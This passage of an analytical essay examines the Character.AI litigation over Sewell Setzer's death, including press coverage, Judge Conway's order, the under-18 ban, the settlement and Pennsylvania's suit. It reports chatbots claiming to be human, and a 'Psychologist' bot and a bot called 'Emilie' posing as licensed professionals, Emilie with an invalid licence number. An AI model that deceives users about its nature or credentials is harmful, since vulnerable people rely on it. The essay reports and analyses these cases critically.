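People assigned responsibility for Setzer's death long before anyone could run such a study. Garcia blamed Character.AI, its founders and Google. The user who created Dany, Setzer's parents and the lawmakers who had left companion apps largely unregulated could each bear some responsibility too.

### Whom White blamed

In the two-sentence passage that We Got This Covered quotes, White called it irresponsible "to have AI" that tries to convince people it is human. He doesn't name anyone there, but Bastos presents the remark as a criticism of Character.AI's chatbots, so White presumably meant the company. He doesn't mention the founders, Google, parents, lawmakers or the users who write characters in the passage, but he may have discussed them elsewhere in the videos.

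The most awkward omission is the users who write the characters, since Sam Zaia, not Character.AI, created the Psychologist bot and chose its profession. But the company supplied the model that generated the bot's replies, offered the bot to other users and decided what warnings they saw. Only the company could change how all such bots answered when someone asked whether they were real. It therefore bears much more responsibility than Zaia, although a user who describes an invented therapist as licensed deserves some blame.

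Shazeer had played down the risks in a 2023 interview with a16z, an investor in Character.AI. He called the characters "just entertainment" and asked what standard people hold a comic book to, according to Dupré in *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*. The same year, he said on a podcast that companion apps would be "super, super helpful" to many lonely or depressed people, Roose reported. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a founder who expects depressed people to rely on his product can't reasonably ask the public to judge it like a comic book.

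Setzer's parents knew much less. Garcia once asked her son whom he was talking to on his phone, and he told her it was just an AI bot, not a person. *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old’s suicide, mom’s lawsuit alleges* (Greenfield, 2024) describes an interview in which she recalled feeling relieved. His answer is further evidence that he knew what Dany was. It also shows that the truth about a bot can falsely reassure a parent, a danger that White's argument about deception doesn't cover. Roose found that the app still had no parental controls in October 2024.

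Some reports described causes outside the app. Bastos wrote that AI was not solely to blame, because depression and suicidal thoughts can have several causes. Roose made a similar point about teenagers' mental health problems, and quoted the Stanford researcher Bethanie Maples, who did not think AI companions were inherently dangerous but saw evidence of danger for depressed and chronically lonely users. If Setzer was already vulnerable, the company may not have been the only cause of his death, but it could still have been at fault for offering the app to vulnerable teenagers without better protection.

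Lawmakers had left it unclear what the company owed such users. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Nover reports in *Is AI responsible for a teen's suicide?* that many experts expected it not to cover chatbots, because the company itself produces the words. Dany was a mixed case, since a user had written its description.

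### How the press told the story

The *New York Times* published Roose's story on 23 October 2024. Other reports followed within about a week, including the Associated Press story on ABC News, Yang's *Lawsuit claims Character.AI is responsible for teen’s suicide* for NBC, Greenfield's guide for parents in Fortune and Dupré's tests for Futurism.

| Account | Leads with | Evidence | Whom it blames | Company's reply | Remedy |
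|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White's videos | Dangers of companion chatbots | His chat with the Psychologist bot | Whoever offers such AI | Unknown | None in the quoted passage |
| Roose | Setzer's attachment to Dany | Interviews, journal, chat logs, own test | The company, in Garcia's words | Yes | None of his own; describes planned safety features |
| Yang | Garcia's accusations | The complaint and its screenshots | The company, in the words of Garcia and her lawyer | Yes | Financial pressure through the lawsuit |
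| ABC News | Setzer's last conversation | The complaint, a children's advocate | The company, in her lawyers' words | Yes | Watchful parents |
| Greenfield | Garcia's warning to parents | The complaint, interviews, a parents' guide | The company, in Garcia's words | Yes | Limits on use, open conversation, professional help |
| Dupré | Suicide-themed bots still online | Own tests, a suicide researcher | The company, for poor moderation | Declined to answer | None spelled out |

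Roose had the best evidence about Setzer himself. The company had raised the issue of edited messages, but Roose found that most of those Setzer received were unedited. The hotline pop-ups were not yet active when Setzer died, and Roose had similar conversations about self-harm on his own account without triggering one. He also acknowledged that Garcia's interviews were part of a media tour timed to the filing and that some critics saw such cases as a cash grab.

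Yang and the Associated Press relied much more on the complaint. Yang was among those who quoted Dany's most damaging reply without the pleas that came with it. But she also reported a detail that supports White. The complaint cites app reviews by users who said they had believed a real person was writing to them. These reviews suggest that some people make this mistake, though a few reviews can't show how common it is.

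Others shared White's concern about blurred reality. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the Associated Press that chatbots "are not licensed therapists or best friends", although companies market them that way. The Week's *Teen suicide puts AI chatbots in the hot seat* also presented the case as a warning about blurring reality and fiction. Greenfield gave more practical advice, listing warning signs such as hours spent alone with a companion and distress at losing access to it. This would help a worried parent, but it leaves much of the work to families who may not know that their child uses such an app.

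Dupré's method was the closest to White's. In 16 conversations with bots that promised mental health support, the hotline pop-up appeared three times, and only two phrases triggered it. One character with 1.5 million chats opened with a suicide role-play. When the tester asked another for a hotline, it objected that it was as smart as human professionals. Dupré showed the conversations to Kelly Green, a suicide researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, who worried that such role-play could reinforce suicidal thinking. After Futurism sent questions to the company, more phrases triggered the pop-up.

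Dupré's counts gave the company something specific to fix. White's video could let viewers watch a conversation, which shows how persuasive a bot is more effectively than a summary does. A video on a channel that large may also have reached teenagers who would never read the *New York Times*, but Bastos gives no view counts or viewers' ages to confirm it. To learn what had happened to Setzer, viewers needed the journal, the chat logs and the company's answers, which White's test could not provide.

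### Judge Conway's order

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim, so her order did not find anyone at fault. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact. Garcia voluntarily dropped Alphabet, Google's parent company, from the case.

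Character.AI argued that product liability did not apply because its app was a service. Courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products, but a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a plaintiff alleged that it had distracted the driver who hit him. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the failure to check ages or the lack of a way to exclude indecent content, but not for her claims about ideas or expressions in the chats.

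Conway treated the bots' human mannerisms as part of their design, although bots display many of them by writing words such as "uhm". White's complaint that the bot claimed to be human is even harder to classify, because a bot can make that claim only in words.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway agreed that Google would not be liable merely because the start-up had used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model had begun at Google, and that Google knew of the dangers through its own research when it supplied computing services tailored to the start-up's needs. If she proved this, a jury might hold Google liable as a component maker or for aiding and abetting.

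The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Conway kept them in the case for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on that point. The founders could then raise the objection again.

The defendants also argued that Garcia's failure-to-warn claim was incomplete because she had not alleged that she restricted her son's use of technology or routinely read software warnings. Conway knew of no legal authority that required a plaintiff to show a history of heeding warnings. She considered it enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers.

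White's argument most resembles the claim under Florida's law on deceptive practices. Conway ruled that Garcia had been specific enough in alleging that characters insisted they were real people and that bots labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist" posed as professionals. Garcia also had to allege that the deception had harmed her son. She had not specifically alleged that he believed the therapist bots were licensed, so the claim went forward on the allegation that he believed the characters, Dany in particular, were real. At a trial, the defendants could have disputed that allegation by citing what he told his mother.

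### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the entire case because users have a right to receive the characters' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of young male customers, but she was not ready to agree that the output was speech.

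The defendants had compared the characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that games communicate ideas, and that the defendants had not shown why words strung together by a language model do the same. She drew on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about social media, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that model's decisions "at this stage", which left her room to decide otherwise later.

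The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, wanted a higher court to settle the question immediately. Its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory and compares AI output to expression that people create with any other tool. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) also argues that she was wrong to rely on Barrett's opinion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the Center for Democracy and Technology in a separate brief. EFF argues that chatbots can express choices made by their creators and users, and that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

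That last example is a good reason not to declare that chatbot output is never speech. Zaia made expressive choices when he described his psychologist chatbot, as a novelist does when creating a character. Neither Dany's maker nor anyone at the company wrote or read the replies to Setzer beforehand, so such a choice is harder to find behind any one of them. FIRE could still answer that readers have rights of their own. Even full protection might not have ended Garcia's case, because American law permits suits over false advertising, and her complaint about missing age checks did not depend on what any character said.

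Garcia's lawyers celebrated the order as historic in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman cautioned that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. His caution was reasonable, since nobody had yet tested the allegations against evidence.

### The under-18 ban and the settlement

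While the case was still going on, Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats with characters for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce a new age-checking system, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Gizmodo reported that the company would limit these users to two hours of chat a day until then, and that it planned to let them make videos, stories and streams with the characters instead of chatting. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, also dates the restriction from 25 November.

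The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators but, as Futurism pointed out, did not mention the lawsuits. One question it cited was how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the conversations themselves can be harmful, the measures it had promised in October 2024 would not be enough.

Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described doubts about whether the age checks would work. According to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026), the families' lawyers also worried about suddenly cutting off teenagers who had come to depend on the bots. The ban did not apply to adults, who could still consult a therapist character.

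Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The filings contained no admission of liability, and the parties did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

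Nearly a week after the settlement became public, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, issued a joint statement crediting the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on safety. In October 2024, the law firm's founder, Matthew Bergman, had told Yang that the company was doing "the bare minimum". The under-18 ban may explain some of the change in tone, but parties that have just settled also have reasons to avoid criticizing each other.

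The settlement is poor evidence of fault, because companies also settle weak cases to avoid costs and publicity. It left open whether strict liability is appropriate for AI. JURIST quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that strict liability could discourage systems that do far more good than harm. His objection is weaker against Garcia's negligence claims, which depended on carelessness.

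### Pennsylvania's suit over a psychiatrist bot

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a bot much like the one White had tested. The state's Medical Practice Act prohibits practising medicine without a licence. Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description was "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

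The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The bot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. It said that judging whether medication might help was within its remit as a doctor. It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered in Britain. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave an invalid licence number.

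Like White, the investigator had one conversation with one bot, but the state has less to prove than Garcia did. Under the Act, it does not need to show that the bot injured anyone, so it can avoid the question of causation that made her case so difficult. According to Levy (2026), Governor Shapiro said Pennsylvanians deserve to know who they are chatting with. White had made a similar complaint eighteen months earlier.

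The law firm Dechert notes that a user created Emilie. A company spokesperson declined to discuss the suit but said that user-made characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. The court may therefore have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software plays a doctor that someone else invented. The disclaimers help the company, but the false licence number does not, because the model probably made it up in answer to the investigator's question.

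Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by 10 November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026): Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Pennsylvania, which is not among them, is relying on its rules for doctors. The governor's office said in *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania) that it was seeking a preliminary injunction to stop bots from posing as licensed professionals. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.
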